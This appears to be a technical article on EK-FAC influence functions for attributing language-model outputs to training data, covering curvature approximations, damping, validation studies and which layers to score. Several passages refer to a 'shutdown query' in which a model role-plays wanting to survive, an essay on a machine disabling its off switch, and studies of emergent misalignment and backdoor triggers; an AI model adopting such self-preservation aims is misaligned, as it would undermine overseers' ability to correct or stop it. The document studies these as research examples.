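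The modules that an EK-FAC fit covers depend partly on the software. Kronfluence supports standard linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions. Bergson supports these and the Conv1D module in which the Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores its weights, but not mixture-of-experts models that store all experts' weights in one fused parameter. The experts usually hold most of such a model's MLP weights, so a study that reports fitting "MLP layers" could have left most of those weights out. Studies can avoid this ambiguity by listing the fitted modules and their parameter counts.

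The remaining choices can differ even within one library. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists six sources of curvature, including K-FAC, EK-FAC and the running statistics of the optimiser that trained the model. Choosing the K-FAC method gives plain K-FAC, and the user has to add a separate option or run the dedicated EK-FAC pipeline to get the corrected eigenvalues. In the two-input example, leaving out this correction would put A first.

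Kronfluence's introductory example fits all EK-FAC factors with one command and sets neither a damping value nor a sample size, so anyone who copies it gets the installed version's defaults. The developers also warn that the library has not reached a stable release. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports using Kronfluence on the MLP layers with the full fine-tuning set, and leaves every other setting at its default. Its eigenvalue formula uses gradients of the training loss, which, taken literally, would mean labels from the data rather than labels sampled from the model. To find out the damping value or which kind of label was used, a reader would need the exact library version and the paper's code.

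## Judging how far the curvature approximation changes the ranking

EK-FAC discards part of the curvature, and damping flattens some of what is left. Researchers have examined whether this changes the ranking by comparing influence scores with the PBRF and by retraining models on parts of their data. In nearly all the comparisons, using some curvature works better than using none, but the size of the improvement varies widely.

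### The 2023 validation

Grosse and colleagues first tested networks small enough that they could optimise the PBRF objective until it converged. They used multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers, trained on two regression datasets and two image datasets, and a 20-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. For each network, they averaged the Pearson correlation with the PBRF over ten random test examples, using 500 random training examples for each. They then followed the same procedure on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries. These included the shutdown query and "inflation", which pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index".

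On every task, EK-FAC and the iterative solver LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did. EK-FAC roughly matched LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. LiSSA makes none of EK-FAC's assumptions about the structure of the matrix, so their similar correlations suggest that those assumptions reduce accuracy only slightly by this measure. LiSSA has errors of its own if it stops before converging, however, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

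They also scored the same 100,000 training sequences with EK-FAC and with the dot product, and compared the top-ranked sequences. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top sequence was a talk about the 300 Spartans who went knowingly to their deaths, which shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the query. The dot product's top sequence was a rambling transcript of a craft tutorial. For the inflation query, EK-FAC ranked an article on cost-of-living increases in Social Security first, and the dot product ranked a glossary of vehicle-history terms first. Of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences for that query, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50.

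A keyword count would miss relevant passages about rising prices that used other words, but a gap of 36 to 10 is hard to explain that way. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern, because the dot product favours sequences with very large gradients. Rescaling all gradients to the same length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity, removes this advantage without using curvature. The 2023 comparison therefore does not show how much of EK-FAC's lead comes from curvature and how much comes from lowering the scores of a few sequences with very large gradients.

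### From a correlation to the top of the list

In an influence study, researchers examine perhaps ten or fifty top-ranked sequences out of millions. A random sample of 500 will almost never include any of them. If the pool holds 10 million sequences, the chance that the sample contains even one of the top 500 is about 2.5%. The PBRF correlation therefore measures agreement on ordinary sequences, and a reader has to extrapolate to the extreme ones.

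A rough calculation shows how risky this is. Suppose that exact and approximate scores both follow a normal distribution over 10 million sequences. The sequence with the highest approximate score will be about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected exact score is 5.2 times the correlation, which corresponds to the following ranks:

| Correlation between approximate and exact scores | Typical exact rank of the top sequence |
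|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 47,000 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, which would normally count as excellent, the sequence shown as most influential might really rank fourteenth. At 0.5, which is still much better than a useless method, the list would probably contain none of the true top ten.

Real influence scores are not normally distributed. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores for most queries follow a power law, and for the shutdown query the fitted law has infinite variance. The top of the list is more reliable than the table suggests if the errors are small next to the largest true scores, but less reliable if the errors also have heavy tails. Heavy tails also make the Pearson correlation unstable, since a few large values among the 500 can determine it. A more direct test would compute the PBRF for the sequences at the top of each method's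 list and for a random sample as a comparison.

### Which simplifications do the most harm

The most detailed evidence on the separate steps comes from very small networks. Hong and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits so that they could compute and invert the exact Hessian. They then replaced the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, its diagonal blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC in turn. To measure the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each, for a total of 5,000 retrainings per setting. They varied training length, network depth and layer width.

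The exact Hessian predicted retraining best, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian close behind or level, followed by the diagonal blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Curvature error increased in the same order. This error is how much a training gradient changes when it is multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian.

The size of an error turned out to be a poor guide to the harm it does. For networks with eight layers, the total curvature error and the total loss of LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC divide up as follows:

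| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to diagonal blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Diagonal blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% (a gain) | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

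After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), ignoring the curvature between layers accounts for 8% of the error but 47% of the lost LDS. Factoring the blocks for EK-FAC accounts for half of the error but 9% of the lost LDS. These shares can differ partly because rankings ignore scale. An approximation that halved every curvature would double every score, giving an error of 100% by this measure, but would not change the ranking.

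At 10 epochs, early in training, most of the lost LDS came from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The 2023 validation could not have detected this loss, because it measured correlation with the PBRF, and the replacement adds no error when the PBRF is the target.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the mismatch between K-FAC's eigenvalues and the corrected ones accounts for most of the error and most of the lost influence quality. Their tables only partly support this. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC is the largest source of error in six of the eight settings, the exceptions being 1,000 epochs and a width of 64 units. It is the largest source of LDS loss in only two settings, and accounts for less than half of the loss in both. (The table for width shows the LDS changes as positive numbers, but these appear to be losses with the minus sign left off.) K-FAC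 is still the worst choice overall, and correcting the eigenvalues takes little extra computation, so the advice to prefer EK-FAC still holds.

The implications for a language model are less clear. Instead of using damping, Hong and colleagues discarded every direction whose curvature was below $10^{-4}$ and inverted the curvature of the rest. A direction with curvature just above the cut-off therefore got a weight of almost 10,000, and one just below it got zero. Damping would have given the two nearly equal weights. Damping at the level used in 2023 could shrink the differences between the methods, but they did not test this.

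They also warn that the ordering itself may not carry over to larger models or to transformers, which share weights across tokens and have attention and embedding layers. Depth is one reason to expect worse results, because in deeper networks more of the curvature lay between layers and EK-FAC's directions matched the true ones less well. But the approximation could also work better in language models, because the theory behind dropping the curvature between layers relies on a large number of output classes, and a digit classifier has only ten.

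### More accurate inverses

If the approximation does harm, a better solver ought to improve attribution. The algorithm ASTRA tests this by using EK-FAC as a starting point. Write $v$ for the query gradient and $r$ for the current estimate of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. Each iteration measures how far $r$ is from solving the equation, passes the remainder through the EK-FAC inverse, and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the result:

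$$r_{k+1} = r_k + \alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}}+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big(v-(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,r_k\big)$$

Here $\tilde G_k$ is the curvature on a fresh batch of data, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping in the EK-FAC inverse. If the method starts from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first iteration gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later iterations restore what EK-FAC left out, including the curvature between layers, because $\tilde G_k$ covers all the chosen parameters together.

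In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ASTRA with EK-FAC by LDS on small regression and image tasks and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA did better in almost all settings and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 with scores averaged over several trained models. The biggest improvement was for a convolutional network, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. We can't infer much about transformers from that result, because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle convolutions.

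A second experiment helps to explain the gains. For two image classifiers, Wang and colleagues kept only the part of the solution in directions above a curvature threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was clearly worse when they kept only the high-curvature directions. These results count against heavy damping. They also count against stopping a plain iterative solver early, since stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ adds roughly $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. For example, stopping after 100 steps of size 0.1 adds about 0.1, a thousand times the damping they set in this experiment.

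*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a way to avoid inversion altogether. Instead of a single trained model, imagine a cloud of models around it, in which a setting of the parameters is more probable the lower its total training loss. Adding a copy of sequence $z_m$ shifts the cloud towards models that predict $z_m$ well. The rate at which this changes the average log-probability of the query's completion is

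$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(f(\theta),\,L(z_m,\theta)\big)$$

A sequence is therefore influential if the models in the cloud that predict it well also tend to favour the completion. If the loss is quadratic, the cloud is Gaussian with covariance $(NH)^{-1}$. If $f$ and $L(z_m,\theta)$ are also roughly linear across the cloud, the expression reduces to the ordinary influence score. A penalty that keeps the cloud near the trained parameters acts as damping. Without the quadratic and linear assumptions, the covariance can include effects that no single curvature matrix represents.

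In practice, one draws models from the cloud of models by adding noise to gradient steps, then records every candidate's loss under each draw. This requires no candidate gradients, but it replaces the errors of a structured approximation with sampling noise. With 1,000 independent draws, a correlation estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. In a pool of 10 million unrelated sequences, several thousand would have estimated correlations above 0.1 by chance, so the method suits small pools better than whole-corpus searches.

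Even a perfect inverse would leave other errors. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets. Averaged over 50 queries, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257. SOURCE, which splits training into a few segments and approximates the curvature in each, reached 0.387. MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the entire training run, reached 0.983. EK-FAC's score is therefore far below what is possible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of factored curvature from that of looking only at the final checkpoint.

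The optimiser is another source of error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow training step by step. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers typically use AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. The study compared the methods' scores with the measured effect of dropping an example from one training step. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, and from 0.330 to 0.665 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. They did not test EK-FAC influence scores, but the formula for those also leaves out the optimiser, which helps determine which parameter settings training reaches when many fit the data equally well.

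### Conflicting results on fine-tuned models

The strongest negative findings come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They checked whether influence scores could find fine-tuning examples that were harmful, shared a test item's class, or shared its backdoor trigger. They tested the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf (a fast approximation designed for LoRA), but not EK-FAC.

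When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, all three estimators did well, and on Llama between 92.5% and 95% of their top matches were harmful. With 20 harmful and 230 benign examples, accuracy on Llama fell to 0.1% for the dot product, 0.3% for LiSSA and 7.3% for DataInf. Comparing the model's internal representations, which uses no gradients, scored 97.7%. But on a set of arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 94% on both models.

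Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to damping. They argue that the curvature matrix of a LoRA-tuned model has low rank, so most directions have zero curvature and the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$. Influence scores would then be little more than dot products. Every zero-curvature direction does get a weight of exactly $1/\lambda$, but with the usual cross-entropy loss and the full Gauss-Newton Hessian, no training gradient has any component in those directions, so that weight doesn't affect the scores. In a direction with curvature 100 and damping of 1, the correct weight is about 0.01, while the identity approximation gives 1, however many flat directions there are. Scores turn into dot products when the damping is large compared with the curvature along the gradients, which low rank alone does not guarantee.

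In their measurements, LiSSA and the dot product nearly tied almost everywhere. On Mistral, both scored 82.5%, 35.0% and 21.2% as the share of harmful examples fell. Heavy damping could produce this, or a solver that barely moved from its starting point. Wang and colleagues note that public implementations usually start LiSSA at the query gradient, where its predictions are identical to the dot product's. In either case, the results do not test accurate curvature. The choice of parameters may also have contributed, since all three estimators scored only the LoRA weights.

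Li and colleagues also argue that parameter changes do not track behaviour, because fine-tuning Llama on harmful and on benign data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, with very different effects on safety. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, so two changes of equal size can have opposite scores.

Li and colleagues mostly assumed that the most influential examples are those in the same category as the query, and counted these as the correct answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence by retraining instead. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful text starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, separated the two with an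 area under the curve of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did, so a method that is better at recognising a category is not necessarily better at finding the examples that matter most in training.

The negative results still matter. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three datasets the representation-based selections produced better models than the influence-based ones. Their study is good evidence against three low-compute estimators on LoRA weights, but it did not test EK-FAC.

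Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of curvature made little difference in their main experiments. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, again with LoRA, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. When they removed the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked most influential and retrained with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order, the misalignment rate fell to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Across this and two other datasets, EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, and they used the faster cosine similarity to compare models.

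Jaburi, Paulo and others studied the same problem in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), which *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as a withdrawn conference submission. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering by influence in that study reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Their summary does not compare EK-FAC with the identity matrix, so the 2026 experiments are the better evidence on curvature.

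Two details help reconcile the near-tie with the 2023 results. The curvature-free method here was cosine similarity, which does not reward large gradients, whereas Grosse and colleagues used the raw dot product. Each method also removed a fifth of the 5,900 examples, or 1,180, so two methods could disagree completely about the top ten and still remove nearly the same data. A developer may reasonably skip the curvature when filtering a fine-tuning set, but the near-tie does not show that it can be skipped when choosing the single most influential passage to quote.

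### A sensitivity check

A researcher can measure how much a ranking depends on curvature without retraining anything. Most of the computation goes into calculating gradients once for a moderately sized pool of candidates, because each candidate gradient can be multiplied by many versions of the query vector at once.

1. Fix the pool. For example, draw 100,000 sequences without regard to the query, then add the top 500 from the list under examination. Analyse the random part separately as well, because the added sequences were chosen by the method being checked.
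2. Score the pool with the gradient dot product, cosine similarity, and EK-FAC at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times each layer's mean eigenvalue. Keep the model, layers and query fixed.
3. For each pair of methods, compute the Spearman correlation over the whole pool and the number of sequences shared by the two top-10, top-50 and top-500 lists. Two unrelated top-50 lists from 100,000 sequences would share 0.025 sequences on average, so even an overlap of five is far above chance, though poor if the aim is to name individual passages. Also record where each method's top ten fall in the other rankings.
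4. Refit EK-FAC on a different sample of the training data and repeat the scoring. If the list changes at low damping and also changes between fits, badly estimated small eigenvalues are a likely cause. If it changes with damping but not between fits, the low-curvature directions probably carry real information, and the choice of damping affects the result.
5. On a smaller model of the same family, compare EK-FAC with an iterative solver such as ASTRA, using the same layers and damping. Run the solver until its top 50 stop changing. Close agreement supports EK-FAC for that model, but less so for a much deeper one, given how the errors grew with depth in the digit networks.

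For a fine-tuned model, the effect of changing the curvature approximation can be compared with training noise. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different training seeds of the same model. If the scores from two curvature settings correlate at 0.95, switching between them changes the scores less than rerunning the fine-tuning would. This comparison covers the whole ranking, so the top lists still need a separate check.

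Finally, someone who does not know which method produced each list should read the top sequences and classify them. For the shutdown query, the categories might be a shared theme, shared phrases only, or no visible connection. If EK-FAC and the solver return different stories about characters facing death, the researcher can still report that the influential text shares a theme with the query, but not that a particular story ranks first.

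## Choosing which layers and parameters to score

Leaving parameters out of the influence calculation removes some of the directions in which a training sequence can move the model, while changing the curvature approximation reweights them. Researchers usually leave parameters out to save computation, but they disagree about which ones matter. They have argued for scoring the last layer, the first layer, the middle layers, only the MLP weights, or all parameters.

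### One term per layer

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, the influence score is a sum of one term per layer, as Grosse and colleagues point out:

$$\text{score}(z_m) \approx \sum_{\ell} \Big[-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\ell f(\theta^s)^\top (G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell L(z_m,\theta^s)\Big]$$

Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$, and $G_\ell$ and $\lambda_\ell$ are that layer's curvature block and damping. Leaving out a layer removes its term without changing the others.

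In a made-up example, the terms for training sequence X add up to 0.01 over the lower third of the layers, 0.06 over the middle third and 0.01 over the upper third. For training sequence Y, the sums are 0.04, 0.00 and 0.05.

| Layers scored | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.09 | Y |
| Lower third | 0.01 | 0.04 | Y |
| Middle third | 0.06 | 0.00 | X |
| Upper third | 0.01 | 0.05 | Y |
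| Lower and middle | 0.07 | 0.04 | X |
| Middle and upper | 0.07 | 0.05 | X |

Sequence Y ranks above sequence X when we score the whole model, but X ranks above Y when we score the middle third of the layers, alone or with either outer third. Both rankings can be right because the scores estimate different effects. A restricted score estimates how much one more copy of the sequence would change the completion's log-probability if training could alter only the scored layers.

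The score splits neatly across layers only because the approximation ignores interactions between them. Consider again the model with two layers of one weight each, whose output is the sum of the two weights, and set the damping to 0.1. Suppose a training sequence pushes both weights up with strength 1 and the query responds equally to both. The block-diagonal score is about 0.91 per layer, or 1.82 in total, so freezing one layer would appear to halve the influence. With the exact curvature, the score is 0.95 with both layers free and 0.91 with one frozen. Freezing a layer barely lowers the score here because the other layer compensates. But if the sequence pushes the weights in opposite directions and the query responds to their difference, freezing one layer lowers the exact score from 20 to 0.91. A layer's share of an EK-FAC score is therefore an uncertain guide to how much the influence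 would change if that layer were frozen.

Each layer's share of the score also depends on how the method treats curvature. Suppose all gradients in one layer were multiplied by ten. In a gradient dot product, that layer's term would become 100 times as large and might determine the ranking by itself. In EK-FAC, the layer's curvature would also become 100 times as large, as would its damping if the researcher sets it as a multiple of the mean eigenvalue, so the term would stay the same. Most comparisons of layers use dot products or similar measures, so their findings may not apply to EK-FAC.

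### The last layer and the word embeddings

Scoring only the last layer takes the least computation because it doesn't require backpropagating through the rest of the network. For a classifier, the gradient at that layer is the outer product of the output error $e$ and the final activation $a$, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is $(e\cdot e')(a\cdot a')$.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument against this shortcut in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They studied TracIn, a method that adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. Their argument starts with bias parameters, which hardly change during training because the updates from different examples mostly cancel. Each update still adds to some example's influence score, so biases can inflate the scores of most examples while explaining little about what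 the model learned.

To measure this, they defined a cancellation ratio for a group of weights $W$:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i \lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

The index $c$ runs over checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The ratio is high if the updates from individual examples are large in total but the weights barely change. In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 biases and 2,555 for the other weights.

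Yeh and colleagues expected the last layer to have the same problem, because different examples have similar internal representations there and so affect the same weights. To test this, they removed the training examples that each layer's scores ranked as most supportive of each test prediction, then retrained the network. If a layer's scores are good, this should lower the output for the correct class.

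| Layer scored | Gradient similarity between examples | Cancellation ratio | Change in output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |
| All | not given | 2,368 | −0.065 |

This is good evidence against relying on the last layer of such a network. The evidence for preferring the first layer to all layers is much weaker. The gap is only 0.012, and scoring all layers did very slightly better in the reverse test, which deleted the examples that most opposed the correct class.

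For a transformer, the first layer is the table of word embeddings, which has one row per word in the vocabulary. A row receives a gradient only if its word occurs in the text, so the dot product reduces to a sum over the words that the two texts share:

$$\sum_{w\,\in\, z\,\cap\, z'} \nabla_w L(z)^\top\,\nabla_w L(z')$$

The gradients pass through all the higher layers and so carry information about context, which makes the score more than a count of shared words. Yeh and colleagues give an example with sentence pairs that all contain "not". The similarity for that word was 0.34 between two pairs that used it as an ordinary negation and had the same label, and −0.05 when one of the pairs used it in "not only".

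They then fine-tuned BERT models as classifiers and repeated the deletion test. For toxic comments, deleting the examples chosen by embedding scores changed the output by −0.100, compared with −0.013 for last-layer dot products and −0.008 for last-layer influence functions, which also use curvature. Inverting the curvature therefore did not improve the last layer's result here, although it should reduce the weight of parameters that every example affects. A baseline that replaced the similarity of activations with TF-IDF word overlap reached −0.067, so much of the embedding score's success on this dataset could come from shared words. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, however, word overlap reached only −0.004, while a version of the embedding score reached −0.198.

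Texts with no words in common are the obvious difficulty for the embedding score. To test this, Yeh and colleagues restricted the candidates to the 5,000 of 50,000 training sentences that overlapped least with the test sentence. The embedding score still did better than the last layer, −0.018 against −0.006, because nearly all inputs share the start and end markers and other very common tokens. When they left those tokens out, the advantage vanished. They also froze the embeddings during training for this test. Training never changes frozen weights, so a score computed on them can't estimate influence through them. It is better understood as a measure of how similarly the model processes two texts.

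For the shutdown query, embedding-only scoring would be a poor choice. Only tokens shared with the query can add to the score, so a researcher who then noticed that influential sequences share words with the query would partly be rediscovering the method. Adding curvature could strengthen this bias. The input to an embedding table is a vector with a single 1 marking the current token, which makes $\Sigma_a$ a diagonal matrix of token frequencies. Rare tokens then have low curvature, and inversion gives them extra weight up to the limit set by damping, much as TF-IDF does. (Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table to produce their outputs. In those, every row receives some gradient at every position, and the sum no longer reduces to shared words.)

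Yeh and colleagues limit the cancellation finding to models trained to produce a single classification, and note that it may not hold for models that generate text.

### MLP weights, with and without attention

Grosse and colleagues give three reasons for scoring only the MLP weights: it simplifies the method, these weights make up most of a transformer, and earlier work had located factual knowledge in the MLP layers. They concede that the restriction probably misses some influence that passes through the other parameters.

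An MLP-only score partly reflects attention, because the inputs to an MLP layer contain information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens, and the gradients coming back contain information from later ones. For attention, the score omits only the effect of changing the attention weights. If a training sequence teaches the model to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase, much of that learning could be in the attention weights, and an MLP-only score would not count it. Similarly, a text that teaches the model a rare word may do so partly by changing that word's embedding, which the score also omits.

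In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a rare direct comparison of how much accuracy this loses in practice. They trained a very small transformer, with about 1.6 million MLP and attention weights, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For each of ten test samples, they scored 500 random training candidates and compared the ranking with one from conjugate gradient, a slow iterative solver that they treated as the ground truth.

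| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Time to score 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention | 0.612 | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP only | 0.523 | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | 5.8 seconds |

Attention accounted for 25% of the analysed weights but 14.5% of the total influence. Bao and colleagues conclude that large-scale studies can save a lot of computation by scoring only MLP weights. In their results, leaving out attention does much less harm than leaving out curvature, but the fall from 0.612 to 0.523 isn't negligible. Attention's 14.5% of the influence is also enough to reorder sequences whose scores are close. The time saved was about a quarter of the scoring time and 2% of the time needed to fit EK-FAC.

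The parameter counts also look odd. A standard block of the kind used has four square attention matrices and two MLP matrices that are each four times as large, so attention should make up a third of the total rather than a quarter. The reported counts of 0.39 million for attention and 1.18 million for the MLP would fit a model with two such blocks if the attention output projection had been counted in the MLP group. If so, the MLP-only score included some attention weights, and the experiment understates the harm of leaving attention out.

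The comparison used a very small model and random candidates, so it is weak evidence about large models or the top of a ranked list. It also left out embeddings, output weights and normalisation weights, so it didn't measure what those contribute.

Including attention need not add much storage. EK-FAC's storage overhead is 5.25 times the weights for MLP matrices and 3 times for square attention matrices, so a block of width $d$ needs $42d^2$ extra numbers for its MLP and $12d^2$ for its attention. Adding attention therefore increases the number of scored weights by half but the extra storage by only 29%. Sindlinger and colleagues recently included attention by fitting K-FAC to the model's linear layers generally, though on compressed gradients.

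Some studies score only one component's weights because that component is what they want to explain. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the training data behind particular internal components of a model, such as the circuits used for learning from examples in the prompt, and checks the result by changing the data. For an output such as the shutdown reply, the natural default is to score all the weights unless there is a reason to leave some out.

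### Influence by depth in the 52-billion-parameter model

EK-FAC gives a term for each layer, so Grosse and colleagues could measure how influence is spread across the layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. They picked 50 queries at random, took the 500 most influential sequences for each, and divided the model's layers into nine blocks. Averaged over all 25,000 sequences, the blocks contributed almost equally. This is a strong argument against scoring only the last layer of a large language model, since the other layers account for most of the score on average.

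Influence was spread evenly across layers on average, but its distribution differed greatly between queries. It was concentrated in the upper layers for simple factual completions and memorised quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For mathematics, programming and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. Influence for role-playing queries, in which an assistant talks about its own goals or survival, was mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends. The pattern was roughly the same in the 810-million-parameter model, but less consistent.

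Scoring only some layers would therefore affect queries unequally. For example, scoring only the upper third would keep most of the influence on a quotation but discard much of the influence on a piece of code. Anyone comparing the two kinds of query could then mistake the effect of the layer choice for a difference in how the model learned them.

Grosse and colleagues also ranked sequences by one third of the layers at a time. They found that the middle third tended to give the most abstract matches, and they show the top sequences for two queries:

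| Query | Lower third | Middle third | Upper third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superintelligent", a role-play about an AI's aims | An article on fake video and surveillance that uses the word "superintelligent" | An essay on why a machine with a goal would disable its own off switch | A business text on organisations that "survive and thrive" |
| "inflation", completed with "the Consumer Price Index" | A US report on the Consumer Price Index | A guide to economic indicators that never names the index | An explanation of retail inflation and the Consumer Price Index in India |

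For both queries, the passages listed for the outer layers tended to repeat the query's words, while those for the middle layers tended to be on the same subject. The claim that larger models generalise more abstractly could therefore look stronger or weaker depending on which layers are scored. But the researchers inferred this pattern from reading the lists, and they report no count of shared words for each third of the layers and no blind classification.

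The inflation query also shows why a ranking restricted to certain layers needs careful interpretation. Most of the influence on that query was in the upper layers, so the middle-layer ranking sorts sequences by a fairly small part of their total effect. The guide to economic indicators may be the best example of influence through the middle layers, but it is not necessarily a leading reason for the model's answer.

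To save computation, the restricted lists were built by rescoring only the 10,000 sequences with the highest all-layer scores, from scans of at least 10 million. This can exclude sequences that score highly in only one third of the layers. In the made-up example, a third sequence, Z, might score −0.03, 0.07 and −0.03. Z would have the highest middle-third score of the three, but its total would be only 0.01. If the cut-off were 0.02, Z would be missing from the middle-layer list that it should lead. The published lists therefore show which sequences score highest in each third among those that are influential across all layers. A full middle-layer ranking might be even more abstract, because it would no longer depend on the higher scores that the outer layers give to shared words. It might also contain more noise, and the 10,000 rescored sequences are not enough to tell.

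An influence score measures where further training would change the output, which need not be where the model already stores the information. Grosse and colleagues say that the abstract matches in the middle layers fit earlier findings that models store knowledge there, but influence on simple factual completions was concentrated in the upper layers. Both findings can hold if an extra copy of a fact mostly changes how readily the model states it, while the fact itself is stored in a lower layer.

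### Layer choice for finding mislabelled data

In the most extensive comparison of layers since 2023, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested which layers best identify harmful training examples in fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B, with eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They then fine-tuned the model, scored each training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-ranked 30%, and retrained. They repeated every configuration with ten random seeds.

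They scored the embeddings, the classification head and four equal groups of attention layers, using gradient dot products, cosine similarity and DataInf. The table gives the DataInf results, which exclude the embeddings because the method was too computationally demanding to run on them. Each number is how often a group of layers led to a better retrained model than the groups it was compared with.

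| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are the better choice. The table supports a slightly looser claim, that roughly the first half of the layers did best in the three larger models. In RoBERTa, the last quarter did best. On Llama, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random, so the ranking of layers for that model only compares methods that did not work.

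Vitel and Chhabra also found little or no correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and the accuracy of the retrained model. They proved that including a weight with high cancellation can help separate a mislabelled example from a clean one, but not that such cases are common. Their ratio uses a single checkpoint, while Yeh and colleagues summed over all of training, so the two measurements aren't quite the same. The comparison with the embedding layer isn't a clean replication either, because Vitel and Chhabra kept the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning.

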